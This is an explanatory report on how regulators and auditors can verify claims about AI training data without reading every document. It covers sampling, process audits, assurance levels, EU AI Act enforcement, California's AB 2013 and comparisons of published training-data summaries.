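# Overseeing AI training without inspecting individual items, and what can still be verified

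## What does it mean to oversee training without reading the data?

Companies train large AI models on collections of text, code and images that run to billions of documents. Outsiders such as regulators, customers or other governments often want to check what went into such a collection. Without examining every document, they can study the developer's policies and records, draw samples, test the filters, or repeat pieces of the training. How much these methods can establish depends heavily on what the company has claimed.

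In this report, the developer is the party that makes a claim about training, and the verifier is the party that checks it. An item is one training document, image or record, or one output of the finished model.

### From web crawl to finished model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

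*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data along with its models, assembled its training text. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Small classifiers then sorted these by topic, into 24 groups, and by quality, into 20 grades. To decide how much of each group to use, the institute trained many tiny models on different blends and compared them. It included some good documents several times and left out many others. With academic PDFs, code and mathematics added, the final mix contained 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens.

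Someone also has to set the order in which the model sees the documents. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to replay the training of their small model, so *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes this order in unusually exact terms. One random-number generator picks which source (web, code, mathematics) supplies the next document. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The software joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, and each training step uses a set range of windows. All the generators start from constants of the run, so anyone who has the data and those constants can work out which text the model saw at which step. In conventional pipelines, by contrast, the order can change with the number of processors.

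What comes out at the end is a file of weights. It contains no list of the documents that shaped it.

### Too much for people, not for machines

These collections keep growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *CuraWeb* (2026) started from 184.9 billion raw web documents and still had 39.1 billion after removing duplicates and blocklisted sites.

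Reading even a billion training documents once would take about 52 million hours, or a year's work for 26,000 people. This assumes that documents average about 1,000 tokens, as they do in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion web documents and 24 trillion tokens. At the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, a billion documents contain about 750 billion words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At $15 an hour, the reading would cost nearly $800 million. By its developer's estimate, the computing for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which was trained on more than five times as much text, would cost $2.75 million.

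That arithmetic rules out human readers but not machines. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including harmful content and personal information. The largest of these models labels 27 documents a second on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. A billion documents would take it roughly 10,300 chip-hours, or about $20,000 at the $2 an hour that the Allen Institute assumes. In one run, on 3,936 older chips, Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours.

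A dataset's size is therefore a poor reason not to scan it. A better reason for caution is that the labels can be wrong. On 3,000 test documents, the same model scored 0.779 on a combined measure where 1 would mean full agreement with the reference labels, which themselves came from another AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A scan shows what a particular classifier flags, which may not match what the verifier cares about, and at a billion documents even a small mismatch affects many of them.

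### Inspection and its substitutes

Item-level inspection means that a person or machine examines every item to judge whether it meets a rule. A keyword search of the whole dataset counts as item-level inspection if the verifier runs it to judge the items. If the developer runs the same search while building the dataset, it is a control, which is a step in a procedure meant to prevent or catch a defect. The verifier can then check whether the control worked, which is a different task from inspecting the items again.

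There are five main substitutes for item-level inspection:

- Documents: the verifier reads the developer's written policies, dataset descriptions, licences and logs. This is cheap, and it leans heavily on the developer's word.
- Samples: the verifier draws some items at random, inspects those closely, and draws a statistical conclusion about the rest.
- Process audits: the verifier examines the procedures that produce the dataset or the model, along with evidence that the developer's staff and software followed them.
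- Partial re-running: the developer hands over a training transcript, meaning the record of the run with its data, order, code, settings and saved intermediate weights. The verifier repeats selected stretches and compares the weights that come out.
- Cryptographic or hardware proof: the developer publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data or weights without revealing them. A mathematical proof, or a signed statement from secure hardware (an attestation), then ties the training computation to what the developer committed to.

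An overseer that can inspect the training data but chooses not to is in a very different position from one that the developer has refused access. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, chooses not to check copyright compliance work by work, in line with *Recital 108* of the Act. An overseer with access can change its mind and pull a suspicious batch, and the developer knows this. If the developer refuses access, the overseer has to rely on whatever the developer releases and can't easily tell ordinary commercial secrecy from concealment.

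The difference also determines which substitutes are available. A random sample requires access to the whole collection, or at least a trustworthy way of drawing from it, even if the verifier reads only a few thousand documents. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes partial re-running, which assumes that the verifier may hold the training data and the weights and will keep them secure. These checks reduce the verifier's work but don't solve the problem of confidentiality. Cryptographic and hardware proofs are the main hope when the data has to stay secret.

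### Four claims about one billion documents

Suppose a developer trains a language model on one billion documents and makes four claims.

1. At most 1% of the documents are machine-generated. This is a composition claim, a claim about what share of the data has some property, and a random sample can test it because the share in the sample tends to track the share in the whole.
2. None of the documents gives hazardous biology instructions. This is an absence claim, and since a single document in a billion would falsify it and a sample would almost certainly miss that document, the evidence has to come from a check on every item or from knowing how reliably the developer's filters catch such material.
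3. Every document passed through a named filter. This is a procedure claim, and because a document looks the same whether or not a filter has looked at it, the evidence lies in logs, code and tests of the pipeline.
4. The developer trained the model on these documents and nothing else. This is a completeness claim, and no study of the declared billion, however thorough, can turn up an undeclared extra document, so the evidence has to connect the finished weights to the declared data.

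Each claim is harder to interpret than it looks. The composition claim is about the share of documents, but a model learns from tokens. In the Olmo 3 mix, academic PDFs make up about 2% of the documents and nearly 14% of the tokens. If the machine-generated texts in the example were about as long as those PDFs, they could be 1% of the documents but 6% of the tokens, and the claim would still be true.

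People easily mistake the procedure claim for the absence claim. OpenAI made a procedure claim about its gpt-oss models when it said it had filtered their training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. That statement would remain true even if the filters had missed something or had checked most documents only briefly, as efficient filters do. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter built to remove text related to biological threats. It first checks every document against a list of keywords. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of the listed terms to reach the threshold and passed with no further check. Only the rest could go on to a trained classifier that assesses meaning, so the classifier needed just 0.83% as much computing as training did, but a dangerous document in unusual vocabulary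 could pass. The Allen Institute's first screen for personal information in PDFs examined only the first page of each. In both cases a developer could truthfully say that every document had gone through the filter, so a verifier of claim 3 needs to find out what the filter checks as well as whether it ran.

Even an honest developer can find it hard to give a complete account of its training data. The Allen Institute says that the data mixes it released are reconstructions of what it sampled during training. Its 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion of the planned 5.93 trillion tokens, then went through a stage on specially selected material, another on long documents, and several rounds of post-training to turn it into an assistant. A developer that claims to have used "nothing else" has to specify which of these stages it means. Completeness is harder to verify when the developer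 is dishonest. A government could repeat every training run in full, but Choi and colleagues point out that it would then have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They also concede that any check using much less computing will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few items.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A verifier who has done some of this work still has to tell others how far they can rely on it. Accountants have a vocabulary for this in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for engagements on matters other than past financial figures, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law. The central idea is engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about a statement that is materially wrong.

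For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, which for claim 3 would be that every document passed through the filter. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts more risk, does less work, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that documents had skipped the filter. This work might include interviewing the engineers and comparing the totals of documents entering and leaving the filter each quarter. Reasonable assurance would typically call for testing the filter itself, following individual documents through the logs, and looking for evidence from outside the company.

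The IAASB lets an auditor give conclusions on different aspects of a subject at different levels of assurance. The developer in the example might get reasonable assurance on claim 1, limited assurance on claim 3 and none on claim 4. The standard also requires suitable criteria, just as strictly for limited assurance as for reasonable assurance. If nobody has defined "hazardous biology instructions" precisely enough for examiners to apply the phrase consistently, an auditor can't give a conclusion on claim 2 at either level.

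Neither level of assurance means certainty. An auditor could wrongly accept the absence claim if the web crawl contained a hazardous document (which accountants call inherent risk), the filter let it through (control risk), and the auditor's own tests missed it (detection risk). The auditor directly influences only the detection risk. The IAASB says that reducing the overall risk to zero is very rarely attainable or worth the cost, because auditors test selectively, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The standard leaves the weighing of these risks to professional judgement, and "reasonable" has no agreed percentage, so a reasonable-assurance opinion is not equivalent to a 95% confidence interval computed from a random sample.

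*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to four assurance levels for the leading AI companies. Limited assurance takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditor largely accepts the company's account of its training. Moderate assurance takes months and costs around $1 million or more. The auditor sees subsets of the training data and samples of the training logs, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. High assurance involves years of continuous access, including to the training data. Very high assurance adds hardware attestation and unannounced inspections, so that the audit works even if the company is determined to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the two upper levels were not yet feasible. They say an auditor at the two lower levels can't detect an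 undisclosed training run, so a developer that trained its model further on undeclared documents could pass.

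## Why do some overseers of AI choose not to look at individual items?

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models two duties related to copyright. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Act gives its reasons for both duties in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Recitals guide how officials and courts interpret the law but create no duties themselves.

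According to recital 107 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should take trade secrets into account and help copyright holders enforce their rights. According to recital 108, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, the AI Office should monitor whether developers have adopted a copyright policy and published the summary, without "verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the data for copyright compliance. The Act leaves the enforcement of copyright law unchanged.

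### What is left for the AI Office to check

Recital 108 can be read in two ways. On a broad reading, the Office may not verify anything about the training data where copyright is the issue. On a narrow reading, it may not judge individual works but may still check that the developer follows its own policy. The narrow reading seems more sensible. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that developers must "put in place" a policy, in particular to identify and respect the opt-outs of copyright owners who don't want their work mined, and a developer has hardly put a policy in place if its engineers ignore it.

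Suppose the developer with one billion documents has a policy that its crawler, the program that collects web pages, must skip every site that has opted out. The Office could read the policy, examine the crawler's code, and ask for a log of skipped sites. It could do this without deciding whether any particular document infringes copyright.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the Office more to check. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The copyright chapter commits signatories to:

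- write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, follow it, and make named people responsible for it;
- copy only lawfully accessible content when crawling the web, which rules out breaking through paywalls and crawling sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers;
- obey opt-outs that software can read, above all robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may fetch;
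- take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and forbid such uses in its terms;
- give copyright holders a contact point, and handle their complaints fairly and within a reasonable time.

Nearly all of this concerns procedure. A signatory doesn't promise that its data contains no infringing document, so finding one wouldn't by itself show a breach of the Code. For example, the site's owner might have opted out a week after the crawler visited. The rule about pirate sites is easier to test, because a verifier can compare the web addresses in the crawl log with a list of banned sites without opening any documents.

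The crawling commitments cover crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. It is unclear how far they apply to a developer that starts from someone else's archive, as the Allen Institute did with Common Crawl.

Recital 108 is only about copyright, so it gives the AI Office no reason to avoid looking at documents when checking, for example, whether the data contains hazardous biology instructions.

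### Cost, courts and trade secrets

The most obvious reason for not looking at individual items is the cost of judging whether each one was copied lawfully. Reading them is inexpensive by comparison, since a classifier can label a billion documents for about $20,000 of chip time. Whether a developer could lawfully copy an article depends on who owns it, whether the owner granted a licence, whether the owner had opted out when the crawler arrived, and how a court would interpret the exceptions in copyright law. An overseer usually can't answer any of these questions from the article's text, and the EU has no general copyright register to consult.

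Even if a lawyer could settle each document in five minutes, a billion documents would take 83 million hours. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Working full time on this alone, those 160 people would need about 260 years to get through one developer's billion documents.

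This is a good argument against assessing every work, but not against checking one. If a publisher supplies the text of a novel, searching a billion documents for passages from it is an ordinary computing job.

A better reason for the Office not to assess individual works is that courts decide what counts as infringement. In the same reply to Parliament, the European Commission pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had yet to rule on the exception for text and data mining in case C-250/25. If the Office had assessed individual works, it would have been applying an exception whose limits the Court hadn't settled, and national courts could have contradicted its findings.

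This division of labour only works if copyright holders can find out that they have a case, because an author who can't tell whether a developer used her book may never go to court. The public summary is supposed to help them. But in August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many AI companies had published only cursory information about their training data, or none.

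Trade secrets are a weaker reason. The recipe for a training set is worth protecting because it could let a competitor skip the Allen Institute's experiments with different blends of text. That is a reason not to publish the data, but not necessarily a reason to keep it from a regulator who would see it in confidence. Brundage and colleagues note that companies preparing a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments in which a restricted team can analyse sensitive information. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried something similar for AI evaluations with PySyft, a software framework from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

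An auditor who works for several AI companies could still carry ideas from one to another, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain material. These are reasons to control who inspects items and where, and perhaps to pay for separate auditors.

### Privacy and the people who do the reading

The privacy argument depends on where the items came from. Most web pages are already public, although gathering them in one searchable place can expose people in new ways. Medical records and private messages raise stronger privacy concerns. Many model outputs do too, because an assistant's answers reveal much of what its users asked, so an overseer that read every output would be surveilling those users, whatever its intentions.

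The developer could reduce the exposure by running a classifier on its own machines and giving the verifier only the totals, so that no outsider reads anyone's messages. This can be a good trade, but the verifier then has to check the procedure instead of the items, establishing that the developer ran the right classifier on the right data and reported the totals honestly.

Reading can also harm the reader. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had labelled passages describing child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. One worker later described recurring visions. Automated filters spare most later readers this harm, but someone may first have to label the examples the filters learn from. That need is shrinking; Idahl and colleagues, for instance, took the reference labels for their document classifier from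 another AI model.

Instructions for hazardous biology are unlikely to traumatise a reviewer, but a larger review team means more people have seen them, and a file of everything the team flagged would give a thief the dangerous material in one place. These risks don't justify leaving the documents unexamined. They do give anyone verifying that the training data contains no such instructions good reason to have software check it first and to show the doubtful cases to a few cleared specialists.

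### Decisions that no single item reveals

All of these reasons rest on the view that inspecting individual items is valuable but too costly, intrusive or dangerous. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, goes further in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), arguing that reviewing single cases directs attention to the wrong place.

Douek writes about how platforms such as Facebook and YouTube decide which posts to remove. She argues that on a platform with billions of posts, the important decisions come before anyone judges an individual post. Managers decide how to write a rule so that software can apply it, how sensitive to make the detection software, and whether to err toward removing too much or too little. Lawyers tend to picture moderation as a long series of small trials, in which a moderator judges a post and the user can appeal, but an appeal might restore one post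 and leave all of those earlier choices unchanged. Douek would rather have regulators require platforms to publish moderation plans and report on the results, separate the staff who enforce the rules from those with commercial or political interests, and study complaints in bulk to find patterns.

The argument also applies well to training data. The Allen Institute discarded most of the web documents it started with, so an inspector who read every document in its final mix would see only what had survived. She would learn nothing directly about the rules that removed the rest, or whether they had removed, for example, most of the writing in some dialect. Similarly, the most consequential choice in the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* was probably the keyword threshold, which let most documents through without a closer check, and an inspector could not learn the threshold from any single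 document.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusions are true of what was examined but not of the company as a whole. For example, a developer might keep separate versions of a model for the public, a particular customer and internal research. An auditor could correctly report that the billion documents used to train the public version were clean, even though the customer's version had been trained further on other data.

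The comparison with content moderation has limits. A user whose post disappears will often notice and complain, so a platform's regulator gets a steady supply of cases that show where the system is failing. People usually don't know when their writing ends up in a training set, so an overseer of training has fewer clues about which procedures to examine.

An overseer also can't judge a procedure without ever looking at an item. To learn how often a filter makes mistakes, somebody has to look at some of the documents it passed and some that it removed. Douek argues against building oversight around individual disputes. That argument is compatible with using individual items as evidence about the system, which is how an auditor would use them.

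### The author whose book is in the data

The main objection to overseeing procedures instead of items is that it doesn't help a person who was wronged by the use of one specific item. Suppose a novelist's book is one of the billion documents, and the developer copied it from a pirate site. The AI Office confirms that the developer has a copyright policy and has published a summary, but it has decided in advance not to look for the wrong done to her.

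The usual reply is that she should seek a remedy elsewhere. Recital 108 leaves her copyright claim intact, so she can sue, and a court can award her damages. An inspection by the Office wouldn't compensate her even if it found her book, because fines under the AI Act go to public funds. If the developer signed the Code of Practice, she can also complain to it directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now runs a complaint tool that is open to individuals as well as companies. The Office could treat her complaint as a lead and ask why the crawler visited a pirate site, which might help other authors too.

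This is a mostly convincing defence of the Office's role in copyright, because somebody else has the job of hearing her case and the power to compensate her. The weak point is again that she has to know or suspect that her book is in the training data, and a summary that lists only the largest sources may not tell her. For the remedy to work, she needs some way to make someone search for her book, even if that isn't the Office.

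The reply that another institution will inspect the items works much less well for the claim that the training data contains no hazardous material. If a document with hazardous biology instructions helps a model assist an attacker, the victims will probably never trace their injuries to that document, and compensation would come too late in any case. An overseer who declines to look at items here can't rely on a court or any other institution to do so, and therefore needs strong evidence that the developer's filters work.

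### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers come in steps.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That wording could cover crawler logs, filter settings, or a batch of training documents, although recital 108 would weigh against asking for a batch to judge its copyright status. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

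The Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission may request access through an API (a way for software to query the model) or by other technical means, "including source code". The article doesn't mention training data. This matters because tests of a finished model can show that it has learned some hazardous biology, but they can't easily show which documents it learned from.

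Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

For the most advanced models, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

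The European Commission soon used its new powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star. A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. On safety, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

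Virkkunen also explained that the Commission sent its copyright questions to developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered its earlier informal questions. That is a sensible place to start with a small staff, and it fits an approach based on documents. But the Commission would have had no reason to write to a developer that published a well-written but false summary on time.

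The Office might still catch such a developer in other ways. Employees can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate route for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knows that the crawler ignored opt-outs could help the Office more than many documents would, but the Office can't control whether or when one comes forward.

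### How much more a private auditor could see

The AI Office can compel answers, but private auditors could oversee training too. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of private audit, called AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much of the training an auditor gets to see. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about training | What could still escape the auditor | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
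|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's written statements about its training processes | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Subsets of the training data, samples of logs, records of computing use | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
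| 3. High | Several years | The training data, with detailed logs and computing accounts | Deception that compromises the monitoring system or involves several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Data and weights open to inspection, with tamper-evident logs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that companies, governments and donors would soon start investing heavily in the technology. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

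For the developer in the example, an auditor at the first level could report that the company says it filtered all one billion documents and that nothing in its paperwork contradicts this. At the second level, the auditor could draw documents from the available subsets and compare them with the logs. This would help check the filtering claim and the claim that at most 1% of the documents are machine-generated, provided the subsets are representative. Brundage and colleagues let the auditor assume this at the second level, but it is a large assumption if the company chose the subsets, because it could have picked ones that look good.

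An auditor can't check the claim that the developer used only these documents until the third level, which involves tracking how the company uses its computing power and looking for undeclared training. Even then, the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues offer covers only undisclosed runs above an agreed size. A short extra training run on a few thousand documents might fall below that size. Only the fourth level is meant to catch relatively small hidden runs.

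An auditor with access to the whole dataset doesn't have to read it. At the upper levels, the auditor can open any part of the data if they suspect a problem, but most of the extra confidence comes from watching the company's computers and decisions over a long period. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An adverse inference is a milder threat than a fine of 3% of turnover, but it doesn't depend on a regulator's willingness to act.

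### What readers still take on trust

The public usually sees less than an auditor does. Brundage and colleagues propose that a company and its auditor could publish a summarised or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one.

Suppose an auditor tests the example developer's biology filter and reports that it misses about 2% of hazardous documents. The developer redacts the description of the test from the public version of the report, saying it would help people slip such documents past the filter. This may be a good reason, but readers can't judge it without seeing the redacted passages. They also can't tell from the rest of the report whether "about 2%" should have been 1% or 10%.

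The reader has to trust that the auditor ran a sound test and objected if the developer removed something for a bad reason, and that the developer let the auditor test the filter it really used. A second auditor with the same access could check the result. Brundage and colleagues propose a partial version of this at the third assurance level, where an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

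## What does a dataset's documentation establish?

A developer's own description of its data is often the only evidence available to the public. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard form for such descriptions years before any law required one. The proposal borrows from electronics makers, who supply each component with a sheet that sets out its properties and recommended uses. To complete a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions in prose about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses it suits, how they distribute it, and who maintains it.

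The typical reader of a datasheet is an engineer deciding whether to use the dataset, and the dataset's creators have little reason to mislead her. A regulator or a novelist reads it for a different purpose, and the developer may prefer to tell them as little as possible. Voluntary documentation has also been patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for a model.

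### The EU's template

The summary of training content that the AI Act requires has to follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Open-source developers must publish one too, and for models released before August 2025 developers have until August 2027. The summary covers all stages of training, from the first pass over web text to the final fine-tuning. Its main fields are:

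- General information: the developer, the model and any model it builds on, the types of media in the data, the size of each type in one of three bands, the languages, and the latest date of collection.
- Public datasets: a name and link for each "large" dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of all the public data used for that type of media, and a general description of the rest.
- Private datasets: a yes or no for data licensed from rights holders. The developer names other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.
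- Crawled data: the crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the period of collection, the kinds of site, and a list of the main internet domains.
- User data: whether the developer trained on interactions with the model or with its other products, and which products.
- Synthetic data: whether the developer trained on the output of AI models, and which models.
- Other sources, such as digitised print or data from paid annotators.
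- Processing: the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

The domain list is potentially the most useful field for copyright holders. A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content came from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If the developer in the example had crawled its billion documents from ten million domains, its list would contain a million domains, and an author could search it for pirate sites. However, MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule.

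A developer that doesn't crawl the web itself can avoid listing domains. If it took everything from Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset, it would name only that archive. Under the 3% threshold, a developer could also leave a collection of up to 30 million documents unnamed if the billion documents all came from public datasets and were of similar length.

The size bands are even less informative, since the middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The campaign group Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition, and it criticised the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for settling on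 ranges.

The Commission chose these limits partly to protect trade secrets. It doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, and it asks for little detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know about their own deals.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since the start of 2022, whether free or paid (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that it may also cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model. The law lists twelve things that a developer must address but provides no template. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses all twelve, for all of the company's systems at once, in fewer than 300 words.

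| What the developer must describe | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
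| 5. Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of it | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed any | Third-party partners provide access to some |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | Some of it may |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Some of it may |
| 9. Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
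| 10. Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | 2021 |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

For several of the items, OpenAI is supposed to state whether something is true, but it says only that it "may" be, so a copyright holder who reads the page learns nothing about her own work. The dates are more specific but still need interpreting. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 in 2020, so "2021" presumably refers only to the systems that the law covers.

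Documentation that follows the listed items more closely doesn't necessarily give better answers. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings, but under the one for purpose, the company writes that its datasets further its mission of uniting emotional and raw intelligence, a claim no auditor could test.

### Two EU summaries, field by field

Summaries that follow the EU's template are more detailed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is seven pages plus a cover.

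| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names Common Crawl | Names Common Crawl; mentions unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Whether Common Crawl holds a given page |
| Licensed data | Ticks "Other" and describes partnerships | Yes | A publisher knows whether it signed a licence |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A site's owner can look for visits in server logs |
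| Crawling period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Logged visits outside these dates |
| Domains | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com | Nothing |
| User data | Not from "the AI model", but from products including ChatGPT | Yes, where users allow it or send feedback | Users can check their own settings |
| Synthetic data | Names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and mentions unnamed models | Gives types of model, no names | Summaries for the named models, where they exist |
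| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | Nothing |

The crawler's name is the most useful of these answers. If a newspaper bars GPTBot in its robots.txt file but finds in its server logs that GPTBot fetched articles anyway, it has evidence that OpenAI's crawler didn't behave as described, even without access to the training data.

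Common Crawl is less helpful, because neither company identifies which of the archive's many snapshots it used. Finding a page there also wouldn't show that the developer trained on it, since the developer may have filtered it out.

Neither company provides the list of domain names that the Commission asked for. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, contrasts this with a lawsuit in which Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping its users' comments, a claim that a Reddit user can't confirm or rule out from Anthropic's summaries.

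Some answers could easily mislead readers even if they are true. OpenAI ticks "no" for data from user interactions with the AI model, then says in the next field that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. Presumably OpenAI takes "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra, which hadn't been released. Anthropic marks audio as "not applicable" but lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data, so the training text could include a podcaster's words even if it used none of her recordings directly.

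Other answers are too vague to be false. The Commission asks for the latest date on which the developer collected data. OpenAI answers that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which would be true even if it collected the rest later. Anthropic uses "some data" in the same way.

A verifier can sometimes learn more by comparing documents than from any one of them. In its EU summary, OpenAI dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. In its California disclosure, it says it began collecting data in about 2018. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as old pages in an archive that OpenAI acquired from someone else. But the Commission meant the summary's crawling-date field for crawling by the developer or on its behalf, so an auditor with both documents could ask OpenAI which crawler was running in 2013.

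### What a good grade means

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five documents to assess, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, after the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could find none. The threat of fines probably helped get summaries published, but it hasn't made them very informative. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for either transparency or usefulness. The French company Pleias got A+ for both.

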